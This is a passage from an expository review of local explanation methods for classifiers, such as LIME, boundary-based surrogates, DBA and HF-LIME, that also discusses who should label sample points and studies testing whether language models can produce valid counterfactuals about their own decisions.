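The two inputs in each pair lie on opposite sides of the boundary, like the last two applications in a bisection, but the distance between them depends on the attack. The fastest version of ABLE takes a single step of a preset size along the gradient and tries a larger one if the label doesn't flip, so it can land well past the boundary. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary show a similar overshoot for one image of a ship. An attack with a distance limit of 0.5 produced an image with a different label 0.494 away, although there was a flip point 0.178 away.

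Khadka and colleagues count 300 queries for the single-step version, compared with the 5,000 that LIME typically uses. This seems to be a minimum, since the method also has to calculate gradients and repeat failed steps. A version that needs no gradients took two to four seconds per explanation, compared with 0.1 to 0.5 for the single-step version.

### Do surrogates fitted at the boundary do better?

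A year after publishing Growing Spheres, Laugel and colleagues used it in a method called Local Surrogate. The method finds the nearest point that the model classifies differently from the input, draws new points evenly from a ball around that point, labels them with the model and fits a linear rule to them. The team first compared it with LIME on points that form two interlocking crescents. LIME's lines had similar slopes for three inputs in different places, even though the boundary ran in a different direction near each one. The lines followed the boundary's overall shape rather than the part closest to the input.

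They then trained random forests on four real datasets and tested each surrogate on new points in a small ball around the input. The ball's radius was 5 percent of the distance from the input to the farthest example in the dataset. The scores below are AUCs. An AUC is the chance that the surrogate scores a random point from one class above a random point from the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The middle column is for LIME with a narrower width σ, chosen for each dataset to give the best result.

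| Dataset | LIME | LIME, tuned width | Local Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescents | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit default | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| News popularity | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis matches | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

Tuning the width closes nearly the whole gap on the crescents but makes little difference on the real datasets, which suggests that the sample's location matters, not just its size. The test points surround the input rather than the boundary point, so the test doesn't favour the new method simply by using the region it was fitted to.

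However, the AUC depends only on how a surrogate ranks the points, so a surrogate for our bank that weighs income and debt correctly but puts the threshold at 50,000 would still score 1. The AUC is also defined only when the ball contains both classes. Laugel and colleagues acknowledge that a ball too small to reach the boundary would make the measure less relevant.

Other comparisons with LIME have found smaller or mixed gains. Adhikari and colleagues tested LEAFAGE on six classification tasks, using six types of model on each. When the model was linear, LIME did significantly better in 11 of 18 cases, although LEAFAGE never scored below 96 out of 100. When the model was not linear, LEAFAGE did better in 5 of 18. Its largest gain was on a decision tree for classifying wines, from 91.9 to 100.

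The result for linear models makes sense because a linear model has the same flat boundary everywhere, so LIME's widely spread sample helps to determine the boundary's direction. The test may also have helped LIME. To include both classes, Adhikari and colleagues enlarged the ball around each input until it contained 95 percent of the test examples with the other label. A ball that large covers much of the dataset, so fidelity within it is hardly local.

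Yadav and colleagues found that BorderLIME was at least as faithful as ordinary LIME and sometimes better. They measured faithfulness as the share of points near the input where the surrogate and the model agreed. If the input is far from the boundary, all of these points have the same label, and a surrogate that always gives that label scores 100 percent. This may be one reason they found no larger difference. The extra search raised the time to generate a proof from 1.2 minutes to 4.9.

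### Recovering a boundary that the researchers know

These experiments compare a surrogate with a model whose true boundary nobody knows. Vlassopoulos and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing a classification rule and checking whether an explanation recovers it.

Their method, local decision boundary approximation (DBA), finds a boundary point with the bisections described above, then samples around it. The number of points needed to fill a ball densely grows exponentially with the number of features, so they instead make two copies of the boundary point for each feature, one with the feature raised and one with it lowered by the same amount. Each sample point is a random weighted average of all these copies. The model labels the sample, and they fit a logistic regression to it as the explanation. Its coefficients estimate the direction in which the decision changes soonest.

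For images, single pixels mean little to a reader, so the method uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the image from that list. The method searches among these lists. Users also label some images for attributes they understand, and the surrogate's weights apply to those attributes.

For the test, Vlassopoulos and colleagues wrote a program that draws flowers from five parameters: petal length, petal width, sepal length, sepal width and colour. A flower belongs to class A if

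0.33 × (petal length + petal width + colour) < 0.5, and

0.33 × (petal length + petal width + sepal length) > 0.4.

The true boundary consists of two flat pieces with known weights. A neural network learned to classify the images with 98.75 percent accuracy, so its boundary should be very close to the true one. The researchers explained the network's decisions on 50 images. They compared the weights in each explanation with the true weights using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of weights point in the same direction.

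DBA scored 0.86 against the nearer piece of the boundary, and a version of LIME adapted to the same attributes scored 0.57. Against whichever piece matched better, they scored 0.93 and 0.72. The gap remained in a simpler test without images, where both methods worked directly on the five parameters and scored 0.998 and 0.77 against the better-matching piece. LIME received only the values 0 and 1 in this test, so its usual reliance on intermediate probabilities can't explain the gap.

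Four standard datasets had no known rule to recover, so Vlassopoulos and colleagues started from each input, moved in the direction the explanation gave, and measured how far they had to go before the decision changed. Shorter distances are better. They included MAPLE, which uses a random forest to weight the training examples in a local linear fit.

| Dataset | DBA | LIME | MAPLE |
|---|---|---|---|
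| Abalone (age of shellfish) | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Breast cancer | 2.03 | 2.57 | 4.68 |
| Arrhythmia | 1.03 | 2.92 | 8.92 |
| Accents | 0.89 | 0.99 | 1.15 |

These averages leave out inputs for which at least one method gave a direction that never reached the boundary. This happened with MAPLE for 29 percent of the breast cancer cases and with LIME for 10 percent of the arrhythmia cases, but never with DBA.

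I trust this table less than the flower experiment. DBA tries several sizes for its sample and keeps the one whose direction reaches the boundary soonest, which is what the table measures. LIME and MAPLE have no such step. Some of DBA's lead could therefore come from optimising the test score, although this can't explain how well it recovered the weights of the flower rule.

Where an explanation is fitted makes little difference when a model's probability rises steadily towards the boundary. In an experiment with a classifier that separated smiling women from everyone else in photographs of celebrities, the average distances were 2.0 for DBA and 2.1 for the adapted LIME. Both methods also showed that the classifier was improperly sensitive to open mouths and blurred images.

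### What the ABLE results compare

ABLE has the largest reported gains. Khadka and colleagues trained three types of neural network on each of six datasets and measured fidelity with R², the share of the variation in the network's probabilities that the surrogate reproduces. The best version of ABLE averaged 0.906, LIME averaged 0.502, and the best of three improved versions of LIME averaged 0.612. For a network that predicts types of forest cover, ABLE scored 0.972 and LIME scored 0.026. A version of ABLE scored highest on 16 of the 18 networks. The two exceptions were both TabNet networks, for which Khadka and colleagues suspect that the attacks have trouble finding small changes.

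These numbers come from different tests. ABLE was tested on points within 0.2 of the input, while each rival was tested on points from its own sampling procedure. LIME's points cover the whole spread of the data, which is much harder for a linear rule to fit. Vlassopoulos and colleagues declined to compare fidelity across methods because they saw no sense in judging one method on a sample that another generated. I think a common sample would be reasonable if the researchers chose it in advance, but ABLE's comparison doesn't use one. The gap between 0.906 and 0.502 therefore reflects both a better fit and an easier region, in unknown proportions.

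The results for stability are more comparable, but the differences are smaller. Khadka and colleagues added a little noise to each input and checked how far the five most important features stayed the same. The most stable version of ABLE scored 0.932 out of 1, against 0.903 for the most stable version of LIME. One of the datasets has only six features, so any two sets of five must score at least 0.67.

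### Staying at the input with a curved surrogate

A local surrogate may fit badly because the sample is in the wrong place or because a straight line is the wrong shape. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary provide some evidence for the second explanation. They drew lines between pairs of flip points. If the boundary were flat, the network's output would stay at 0.5 along these lines. In the examples they plotted, the output moved away from 0.5, and they conclude that the boundary was far from linear even locally.

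*Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) introduces HF-LIME, which keeps the sample centred on the input but changes the surrogate. It also replaces LIME's sampling with N-ball sampling, which picks a random direction and then a distance. Closer points are drawn more often, in line with the weights LIME would give them. Every point then has full weight in the fit, whereas LIME gives distant points almost none.

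The second change replaces the linear model with multivariate adaptive regression splines. These splines add up hinge functions such as max(0, x − t), which is zero until a feature x passes the value t and then rises in a straight line. Suppose our bank also reported a probability of acceptance that stayed near 0 up to a score of 25,000, climbed steeply and levelled off near 1 at 35,000. A few hinges can fit this shape more closely than a straight line can.

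Shrestha and colleagues compared HF-LIME with LIME and with LEMON, which samples the same way as HF-LIME but fits a linear surrogate. They used five datasets, three types of model and six neighbourhood widths, and measured the typical error in the predicted probability on 50,000 points around each input. LEMON's error was on average 47 percent lower than LIME's, so better sampling helped, and HF-LIME's was 32 percent lower than LEMON's, so the curved surrogate helped too. For a random forest trained on wine data, at LIME's default width, the errors were 0.376 for LIME, 0.124 for LEMON and 0.065 for HF-LIME. But for a neural network trained on breast cancer data, the error rose from 0.228 with LEMON to 0.287 with HF-LIME.

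None of the methods in this comparison samples around the boundary. The experiment therefore shows that a curved surrogate at the input usually beats a straight one at the input, but it doesn't show that either beats a straight one at the boundary. One could also fit a curved surrogate at the boundary, which would separate the effect of shape from that of location.

Curved surrogates are also harder to read. A linear model has one coefficient per feature, while a feature in HF-LIME can have several hinges, each with its own coefficient. Shrestha and colleagues combine each feature's coefficients into one number, which depends on how they combine them. For example, a steady slope of 3 can consist of two hinges, one on each side of t, with coefficients of 3 and −3. Adding these gives an importance of zero to a feature with a strong and constant effect.

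Nanavati and Prasad (2023), in *CLIMAX*, also sample around the input, but they widen the sample until it contains every class, balance the classes, and fit a logistic regression. Their data therefore crosses a boundary, though they don't search for the nearest part of it. They report that their explanations are more consistent than LIME's.

The width of the sample remains a problem wherever the sample is placed. *Is this the Right Neighborhood?* describes the trade-off for linear fits. If the neighbourhood is too small, the points are so alike that the fitted coefficients become unstable. If it is too large, it covers several pieces of the model with different slopes, and a single line fits none of them well.

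### Different questions, different scores

Much of the disagreement arises because the researchers measure different things. Laugel and colleagues test whether a surrogate can separate inputs the model accepts from those it refuses. Shrestha and colleagues test whether the surrogate reproduces the model's probability around the input. A surrogate can do well on one test and badly on the other. In the arrhythmia data, MAPLE reproduced 95 percent of the variation in the model's probabilities on its own sample, compared with 61 percent for LIME. Yet inputs had to move about three times as far along MAPLE's directions as along LIME's to reach the boundary, and nearly nine times as far as along DBA's.

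Vlassopoulos and colleagues argue that explanations of classifiers should depend only on the decision boundary. They give the example of a rejected mortgage applicant, who may not care that a better credit score would have lowered their estimated probability of default from 0.62 to 0.61, but would probably care what would have changed the decision. They add that the probabilities are often unreliable, because developers usually train classifiers to get the class right.

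The argument is convincing for people who receive a yes or a no, but weaker when someone uses the score itself, as a lender does when it sets interest rates by estimated risk. A surrogate fitted at the boundary may also describe people quite unlike the one who asked. The nearest possible boundary point to Ana has an income of 30,000 and no debt, so a surrogate fitted there describes applicants who earn 12,000 more than she does. This does no harm in our example because the bank applies the same rule to everyone. If the bank treated debts above 10,000 more harshly, the surrogate would miss the part of the rule that applies to her now.

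Vlassopoulos and colleagues found a real case in which the two kinds of explanation conflict. They trained a classifier on the records of 303 patients to detect heart disease and explained its decision for one patient. According to DBA, a higher count of major blood vessels, a feature ranging from 0 to 3, strongly raised the probability of heart disease, while LIME gave it a strong effect in the opposite direction. DBA's direction also reached the boundary sooner than LIME's.

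Both signs can be correct for the same model. Suppose it predicts a 40 percent probability of disease for a count of 0, 35 percent for 1 and 55 percent for 2. For a patient with a count of 0, a small increase lowers the probability, but a larger one changes the decision to "disease". A doctor asking what would change the decision needs the positive sign, and one asking how the probability responds to a small change needs the negative sign. LIME may not give the second doctor the right answer, because its default width for these records was about 2.5 standard deviations, which makes its coefficients describe an average over a large share of the patients.

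## Who should label the points: the model, a person or chance?

An explanation describes a model, so the right label for an input is whatever the model returns, even when the model is wrong. Suppose a bank's model makes the correct decision for 900 of 1,000 applicants. A surrogate that always gives the correct decision has an accuracy of 100 percent but a fidelity of 90 percent, because it disagrees with the model on the 100 applicants the model gets wrong.

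A surrogate that perfectly copies a model with 90 percent accuracy has 100 percent fidelity and 90 percent accuracy. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) derives a general version of this for distillation, in which a student that perfectly imitates its teacher is as far from the truth as the teacher is.

Using the correct labels instead of the model's own outputs makes a surrogate more misleading when the points lie near the model's boundary. Suppose a classifier accepts numbers from 0.62 upwards, but the correct threshold is 0.52. If the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the classifier is 90 percent accurate, and all its errors lie between 0.52 and 0.62. In a sample of 100 points spaced evenly from 0.57 to 0.67, the classifier rejects half, but all of them should be accepted. A surrogate fitted to the correct labels would accept them all, so it would agree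 with the classifier on only half the points and would not show where the classifier's threshold is. When every input has one correct answer, a two-class model's errors fill the gap between its own boundary and the correct one, so a sample taken around the model's boundary tends to include many of them.

The example also shows that a surrogate can have a fidelity of 90 percent and still reveal little about the model. A surrogate that always gives the correct decision would agree with this model on 90 percent of all inputs, and anyone who solved the task could build it without querying the model. Agreement on the inputs that the model gets wrong is a more demanding test, and this surrogate would score zero on it.

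### Labels from people

Jacovi and Goldberg, in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, make a similar argument about tests of explanations. They advise against using gold labels, the answers that people consider correct. We should be able to explain a model's wrong predictions as well as its right ones, and such a test favours explanations that match what people think the model should do. They also advise against asking people whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who could judge that would already understand the model.

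They also do not accept better decisions by users as evidence of faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would trust answers with sensible-looking highlights and so make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

There is also the practical problem that people may make mistakes when they have to label one image after another. In 1992 Eric Baum and Kevin Lang tried Baum's algorithm, which finds a flat boundary by bisecting the line between two examples, on handwritten digits, with people answering the queries. *Learning Using Local Membership Queries* (Bary, 2015) reports that they expected such mistakes, so they let people scan through the images with a mouse and click on one that seemed to lie at the edge of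 recognisability.

The results were poor. Three standard methods trained on ordinary labelled images did better. A baseline that needed no queries also did better. It placed the boundary halfway between one example of each digit, at right angles to the line joining them. Only a randomly tilted boundary through the midpoint did worse.

The images were the main difficulty. In *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (1997), Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues describe a typical one as a random-looking blur midway between a 5 and a 7, about which people gave very inconsistent answers. They add that, according to psychology research, people are usually inconsistent about where a concept ends. *Learning using Local Membership Queries* (2012), which Bary's thesis builds on, proposes asking only about inputs that differ from a real example in a few places. Bary argues that the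 failure is weak evidence about human labels in general, because finding the edge between two digits is unintuitive and the algorithm made no use of ordinary examples.

A model returns an output for a blur as readily as for a clear digit, and a deterministic model returns the same output every time. Before the digit experiment, Baum and Lang had tested query learning with a neural network answering the queries, in *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries*. Baum's proof covered networks with up to four hidden units, but in the tests the method learned far more complicated functions. When the target network had 30 or 50 hidden units, networks trained in the usual way, on examples alone, got stuck after 150 hours of computing and fitted only 90 percent of their training data.

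### Random labels and random inputs

We can learn about a model from how it labels random inputs, but we can't learn anything about it from random labels, because they don't depend on what the model does. Even next to the boundary, a coin toss is no substitute for the model's answer. For example, a deterministic model with a threshold of 0.62 refuses 0.619 every time, and that refusal helps to locate the threshold.

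Random labels are still useful as a control. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced them for probes. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a language model's internal activations. It may succeed because the activations represent parts of speech, or because it has memorised which words are usually nouns. Hewitt and Liang therefore give each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and train the same kind of probe to predict these tags. Since the tags follow no linguistic pattern, the probe can only memorise them. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one.

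A linear probe identified 97.2 percent of the real tags and 71.2 percent of the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network identified 97.3 and 92.8 percent, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two did about equally well on the real tags, but the network's score is much weaker evidence about the activations because the network did almost as well on the random tags.

Surrogates need a similar check. If we label 42 points "accept" or "refuse" at random, a linear rule with 20 features and an adjustable threshold can fit all the labels about half the time, provided the points have no special arrangement. A perfect match on a small boundary dataset may therefore not be evidence that the surrogate reproduces the model, and it is safer to measure fidelity on points not used to fit the surrogate.

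Researchers still use control tasks as a baseline and adapt them to the shortcut they want to rule out. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict from a language model's internal state whether the model will succeed. A probe could do this by detecting the state's position and predicting the success rate there. The control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate. All 50 probes in the main experiments beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUC for one model and 0.263 for another.

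The control is rough. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that Hewitt and Liang's random task doesn't resemble language. In real text "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control it always has the same tag, so pure memorisation is the best strategy. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on the random task falls substantially when the activations come from a random model. The score therefore depends on both the activations and the probe's capacity to memorise.

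### Labels from a second model

Researchers who lack human labels sometimes use labels from another model instead. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues show how this can go wrong in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026). A post-hoc concept bottleneck model explains an image classifier in terms of concepts such as "striped" or "red". It estimates from the classifier's internal activations how strongly each concept is present, then predicts the class from those estimates alone. To learn the concepts, it needs images with concept labels. Few datasets include such labels, so developers often get them from models that match images with text.

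The team used artificial images of coloured and textured shapes, for which they knew the correct concepts. They trained the concept layer on labels from four sources and checked how often it identified concepts correctly. They then predicted which of 36 classes each image belonged to, using a final classifier trained on the layer's outputs and, separately, the correct rule for turning concepts into classes. The table gives the percentage correct.

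| Source of concept labels | Concepts | Classes, trained classifier | Classes, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels with 25% random errors | 98 | 100 | 98 |
| CLIP | 56 | 99 | 54 |
| DINOv3 | 58 | 100 | 78 |
| Grounding DINO | 85 | 100 | 4 |

The trained classifier was almost perfect in every case, so its accuracy did not indicate a problem. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that even meaningless random concepts can give high accuracy if there are enough of them, because the final classifier can use them to reconstruct the original activations.

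Random errors did little harm here because they are unrelated to the activations. For the usual ways of fitting a concept layer, the fit recovers the correct concepts if the average of

(borrowed label − correct label) × activation

is zero for every activation. Random errors cancel out in this average, but systematic ones do not. If the second model reports "boat" whenever there is water in the picture, the concept layer learns to report boats where there is only water. One of the team's measures doesn't fit this account, however. The directions that the layer learned for the concepts were almost unrelated to the correct directions in all four cases, including the one with random errors.

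Schmalwasser and colleagues call a concept layer faithful if it recovers the correct concepts, which is different from describing what the model does. But the distinction between random and systematic errors applies to decision labels too. If a model accepts inputs above a threshold of 0.62 and we flip a random quarter of its labels, inputs just above the threshold are still labeled "accept" three times in four and inputs just below it one time in four, so we can recover the threshold with enough labels. A person who labels the same inputs correctly will always disagree with the model between 0.52 and 0.62, and more of these labels will never reveal the model's threshold. A language model's own account of where its decisions change could also be systematically wrong, so it has to be checked against the labels the model gives.

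An explanation can use human labels for its concepts and the model's labels for the decision. "Striped", for example, is a human word, so people's use of it is the right standard for labelling stripes.

### What the model's labels leave out

A class label doesn't show how confident the model was. In *UFO*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) fitted explanations to a network that recognises types of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Some explanations had to match the network's scores for all the classes under study, and others only its predicted class. In one comparison covering 20 types of scene, the average distance between the explanation's scores and the network's was 2.2 for the first kind and 23.8 for the second. Some gap was expected because only the first kind was meant to match the scores, but its size shows how much an explanation can get wrong when it is fitted only to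 the predicted class. The team suggests that developers debugging a model need the scores, while the class may be enough for people who only want to understand one prediction.

When a model chooses at random, labelling states by repeated queries also takes the most queries at the boundary. Suppose a driving policy brakes with a probability of 80 percent in one state and 55 percent in another. In the first state, the majority of seven queries is "brake" about 97 percent of the time. In the second, it takes about 270 queries for the majority to be "brake" 95 percent of the time. At exactly 50 percent, neither choice is more likely. If the policy's probabilities are available, it's much more efficient to read them directly.

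Angluin and colleagues note that repeating a query works when the errors are independent, but not when the same query always gets the same wrong answer. Even with independent answers, the estimates can remain too noisy to learn from. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) trains language models to state their confidence in their answers. In one version, the label is how often repeated samples agree. On the 20% of questions where these labels differed most from confidence estimates read from the model's internal states, the trained model missed its own labels by 0.415 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers conclude that the labels were too noisy to fit there, which limits how faithful this kind of imitation can be.

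Labels also can't distinguish between models that reach the same decisions in different ways. One program could calculate income minus twice debt, and another could look up each applicant in a table of the same decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that many tests of faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. Under that assumption, both programs should get the same explanation.

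### When imitation falls short

Even unlimited labels from the model don't guarantee that a surrogate will match it. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) trained surrogates, called students, on the probabilities from the original model, called the teacher, without using the correct labels. With a small network that reads handwritten digits, student and teacher agreed on over 99 percent of test images. With a larger network that sorts photographs into 100 classes, they agreed on fewer than 80 percent, although the student had the same architecture as the teacher and 50,000 extra synthetic training images.

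The student could have matched the teacher exactly by learning the same weights. Stanton and colleagues traced the failure to optimisation, the search for good weights. In a simplified experiment, the student agreed with the teacher on only 79 percent of its own training data after 300 passes and 83 percent after 5,000. Starting the student from a mixture of random weights and the teacher's final weights made no real difference when the teacher's share was 25 percent or less. At 37.5 percent, agreement rose to nearly 100 percent.

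This problem shouldn't affect the linear surrogates that most local methods use. Logistic regression has no inferior local solutions where the search can get stuck, so if it fails to match the model, the likely reason is that a flat boundary is the wrong shape. Students that are neural networks are subject to both problems.

Stanton and colleagues also tested how much of the agreement between student and teacher came from imitation. If one model is right 75 percent of the time and another 95 percent, they must agree on at least 70 percent of inputs, even if neither has learned from the other. They therefore trained extra students on an unrelated teacher. These students often agreed with the original teacher nearly as much as its own students did, which suggests that much of the agreement came from student and teacher both being right.

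*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues, 2025) also finds that students never agreed fully with their teacher, although those that agreed more tended to gain more accuracy from distillation. With a tenth of the training data for the 100-class photograph task, the teacher's probabilities raised a student's accuracy from 35 to 61 percent. Gains were consistently smaller when students learned from the teacher's predicted classes instead of its probabilities. For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) finds that agreement with the teacher correlates only weakly with performance, so a student's accuracy is a poor substitute for measuring that agreement.

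Agarwal, Khare and Kumar (2026) report closer imitation in *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* They distilled six networks that classify sprays of particles from a collider, and the students copied even mistakes that only their own teacher made. This is better evidence of imitation than overall agreement, because a student could not pick up such mistakes just by getting better at the task. The students also trained on the correct labels, which should have made them less likely to copy the mistakes.

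### What human labels are for

Human labels can show whether a model's boundary is in the right place. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) have experts make small changes to test examples that usually alter the correct answer. In a sentence about an astronaut's career, for instance, replacing "once she was picked" with "before she was picked" reverses the order of two events. Unlike an adversarial example, which changes the model's answer but not the correct one, a contrast set tests whether the model's answer changes when the correct answer does. The experts write the changes without consulting a model, so that the test doesn't depend on one model's quirks.

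Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten language datasets, and on every one, the model they tested did worse than on the original test. Accuracy on film reviews fell from 93.8 to 84.2 percent, and the score on a reading test that involves arithmetic fell from 79.9 to 54.2. People did almost equally well on the original and altered film reviews, at 94.3 and 93.9 percent. But the team also tested people on three other datasets, and on one of these the human score fell by 6.8 points.

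A failure on a contrast set shows that the model's boundary is in the wrong place near that example. Passing is much weaker evidence that the boundary is right, because experts can't label every input nearby. A contrast set may also lie entirely on one side of the model's boundary. If the correct threshold is 0.52, an expert might write examples at 0.51 and 0.53. The model with a threshold of 0.62 refuses both. This reveals an error, but shows only that the model's threshold is above 0.53. To find it, we have to query the model on higher numbers.

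One of the ten tests used a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of sentences. In "They demanded talks with great urgency", the last three words describe the demanding, but in "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the words from "with" onwards describe the talks. The parser handled every version correctly in only 17.3 percent of such sets of similar sentences. Gardner and colleagues could tell from the human labels how often the parser was wrong, but they had to look at its own answers to find out how it was deciding. They concluded that it linked "with" to whichever of "demanded" and "talks" more often goes with that word, and almost never used the words that followed.

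## Can a language model say where its own decisions change?

Unlike the parser that Gardner and colleagues tested, a language model will describe how it decides if we ask it to. If a language model made our bank's loan decisions, we could ask it what Ben would have to change to get his loan. Its answer would be a prediction about its own decisions, which can be wrong, whereas querying it on an altered application would give us the decision itself.

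We can check with one query whether the suggested change works, by submitting the altered application in a new conversation and seeing whether the decision flips. Checking whether it is the smallest change that works is much harder, because there may be a smaller one that nobody has tried.

### A test on every possible case

In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) invented three tasks small enough that they could query a model on every possible input. In the first, the model judges from age and education whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars (80 ages and 24 levels of education make 1,920 cases). In the second, it judges from a house's area, bedrooms, bathrooms and floors whether the house costs more than 1.5 million dollars (1,600 cases). In the third, it judges from age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol whether a patient has heart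 disease (1,936 cases). The researchers tested seven models: Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two versions of DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3.

For each case, a model gave its decision and then wrote a revised version of the case that should reverse that decision. The team scored these self-generated counterfactuals on three measures.

- Validity is the share of counterfactuals that get the opposite decision in a new conversation.
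- Excess distance is how much farther the counterfactual is from the original than the nearest case with the opposite decision. The average covers valid counterfactuals only.
- Exact match is the share of all cases for which the model finds a nearest case with the opposite decision.

The distance between two inputs is the change in each feature divided by that feature's range, averaged over all the features. In the house data, an extra bedroom counts as 0.0625 and an extra 500 square feet as about 0.013. The smallest and largest possible houses are a distance of 1 apart.

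The models were first asked for a revised case, with no mention of the size of the change. In separate runs, they were asked for the smallest change that would flip the decision and were given the definition of distance. The table gives percentages averaged over the seven models.

| Task | Validity, any change | Validity, smallest change | Exact match, any change | Exact match, smallest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
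| Income | 97 | 36 | 8.5 | 18.1 |
| House prices | 96 | 20 | 0.0 | 12.4 |
| Heart disease | 98 | 27 | 0.1 | 14.4 |

When the models weren't asked for a small change, their counterfactuals nearly always flipped the decision, but most changed the input much more than necessary, and only 2.89 percent were minimal. o3's counterfactuals always flipped the decision, but in the house data they overshot the nearest flip by 0.42 on average. When the target was a price above 1.5 million, o3 returned the largest house in the dataset in 46 percent of cases, which doesn't show how small a change would have been enough.

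When asked for the smallest change, the models usually didn't change the input enough to flip their decision. Validity on the income data fell from 97.14 to 36.30 percent. Exact match across the three tasks rose to 14.9 percent, and no model exceeded 32 percent on any task. But on the income data, the larger DeepSeek model found the nearest flip in only 4.2 percent of cases when asked for it, compared with 19.7 percent when not.

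More than half of the counterfactuals that still flipped the decision were exactly minimal. This doesn't necessarily show precise self-knowledge. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues point out that a tiny edit sometimes crosses the boundary because the original case was already next to it. A rule that always made the smallest possible edit in the right direction would also produce few successes, most of them exactly minimal. On these tables, querying the cases in order of their distance from the original works better, because it is certain to find the nearest flip.

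### Why do the small edits fail?

A language model's answer can depend on the wording of the question, so a counterfactual might fail only because the boundary is unstable. To check this, the team had o3 write 50 versions of the income question and collected Llama 3.3 70B's answers to each. The answers were stable except in a narrow band around the boundary. Of the counterfactuals that originally failed, 91.4 percent failed under all 50 versions. For this model and task, an unstable boundary can therefore explain at most 8.6 percent of the failures.

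Difficulty with the distance measure doesn't explain the strongest models' failures either. In a separate test, the models picked which of four houses was closest to a given one. The three reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, were right at least 98 percent of the time. The others scored between 58 and 72 percent, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. One of the reasoning models, o3, made no mistakes on this test, yet about 60 percent of the minimal changes it proposed to houses failed to flip its decision.

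The remaining possible cause is poor self-prediction. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues read 30 of the larger DeepSeek model's reasoning traces and found no explicit attempt by the model to predict its own answer to the revised case. It often reasoned as if the boundary belonged to some other model. The researchers then wrote a prompt that required at least five candidates and a prediction for each. Validity on the house data rose only from 21.44 to 23.34 percent, and the valid counterfactuals overshot slightly more. The team suggests that standard training does not encourage models to learn how they would answer in a separate conversation.

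### Counterfactuals for texts and sums

Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) tested validity more broadly in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, using seven open models and six datasets. In one example, Llama 3.1 70B correctly works out that a parcel weighs 16 pounds. The researchers then ask it to revise the problem so that its answer becomes 25. It changes the first ingredient from 2 pounds to 3, which makes the correct answer 22; 3.5 pounds would have made it 25. When given the revised problem in a new conversation, the model answers 26.

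On these arithmetic problems, between 0 and 13 percent of the counterfactuals produced the target answer. The test is hard because a counterfactual has to produce one particular number and the models answer without showing their working, so the low scores reflect weak arithmetic as well as weak self-prediction. On short film reviews, where the target was just the opposite sentiment, the share that produced the target ranged from 42 to 99 percent. On descriptions of people and their incomes, it ranged from 6 to 100 percent among the six models that reliably produced counterfactuals.

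Validity changed a great deal when the earlier conversation, including the target, stayed in the model's context. For one Mistral model, it rose from 0 to 86 percent on the arithmetic problems with the same counterfactuals. In other cases it fell, for example from 90 to 77 percent for a Llama model on yes-or-no decisions about people. Testing in the same conversation can therefore be misleading, and it's safer to start a new one.

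Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models on film reviews and on pairs of sentences where one may follow from the other. With each doubling of model size, the share of edits that flipped the model's answer rose by about 12 percentage points. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues had found no clear link between a model's general ability and its performance. The tasks may explain the difference, since replacing "terrible" with "great" can flip the answer on a review even if the model doesn't know where its decision boundary is. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how much text each edit changed, but not whether a smaller edit would have worked. When they first asked the model which words had decided its answer, its edits became smaller but flipped the answer less often.

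### Explanations that help to predict a model

An explanation can be useful even if it doesn't locate the boundary. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), Mayne, Kang and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted the original model's answer for a second patient who differed in one or two features, once without the explanation and once with it. The study used 7,000 such pairs from seven datasets.

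The researchers report the gain as a share of the largest gain possible:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If explanations raise accuracy from 70 to 79 percent, they add 9 of the 30 points available, a gain of 30 percent. The 18 models had gains of between 11.0 and 36.5 percent. Accuracy itself rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points.

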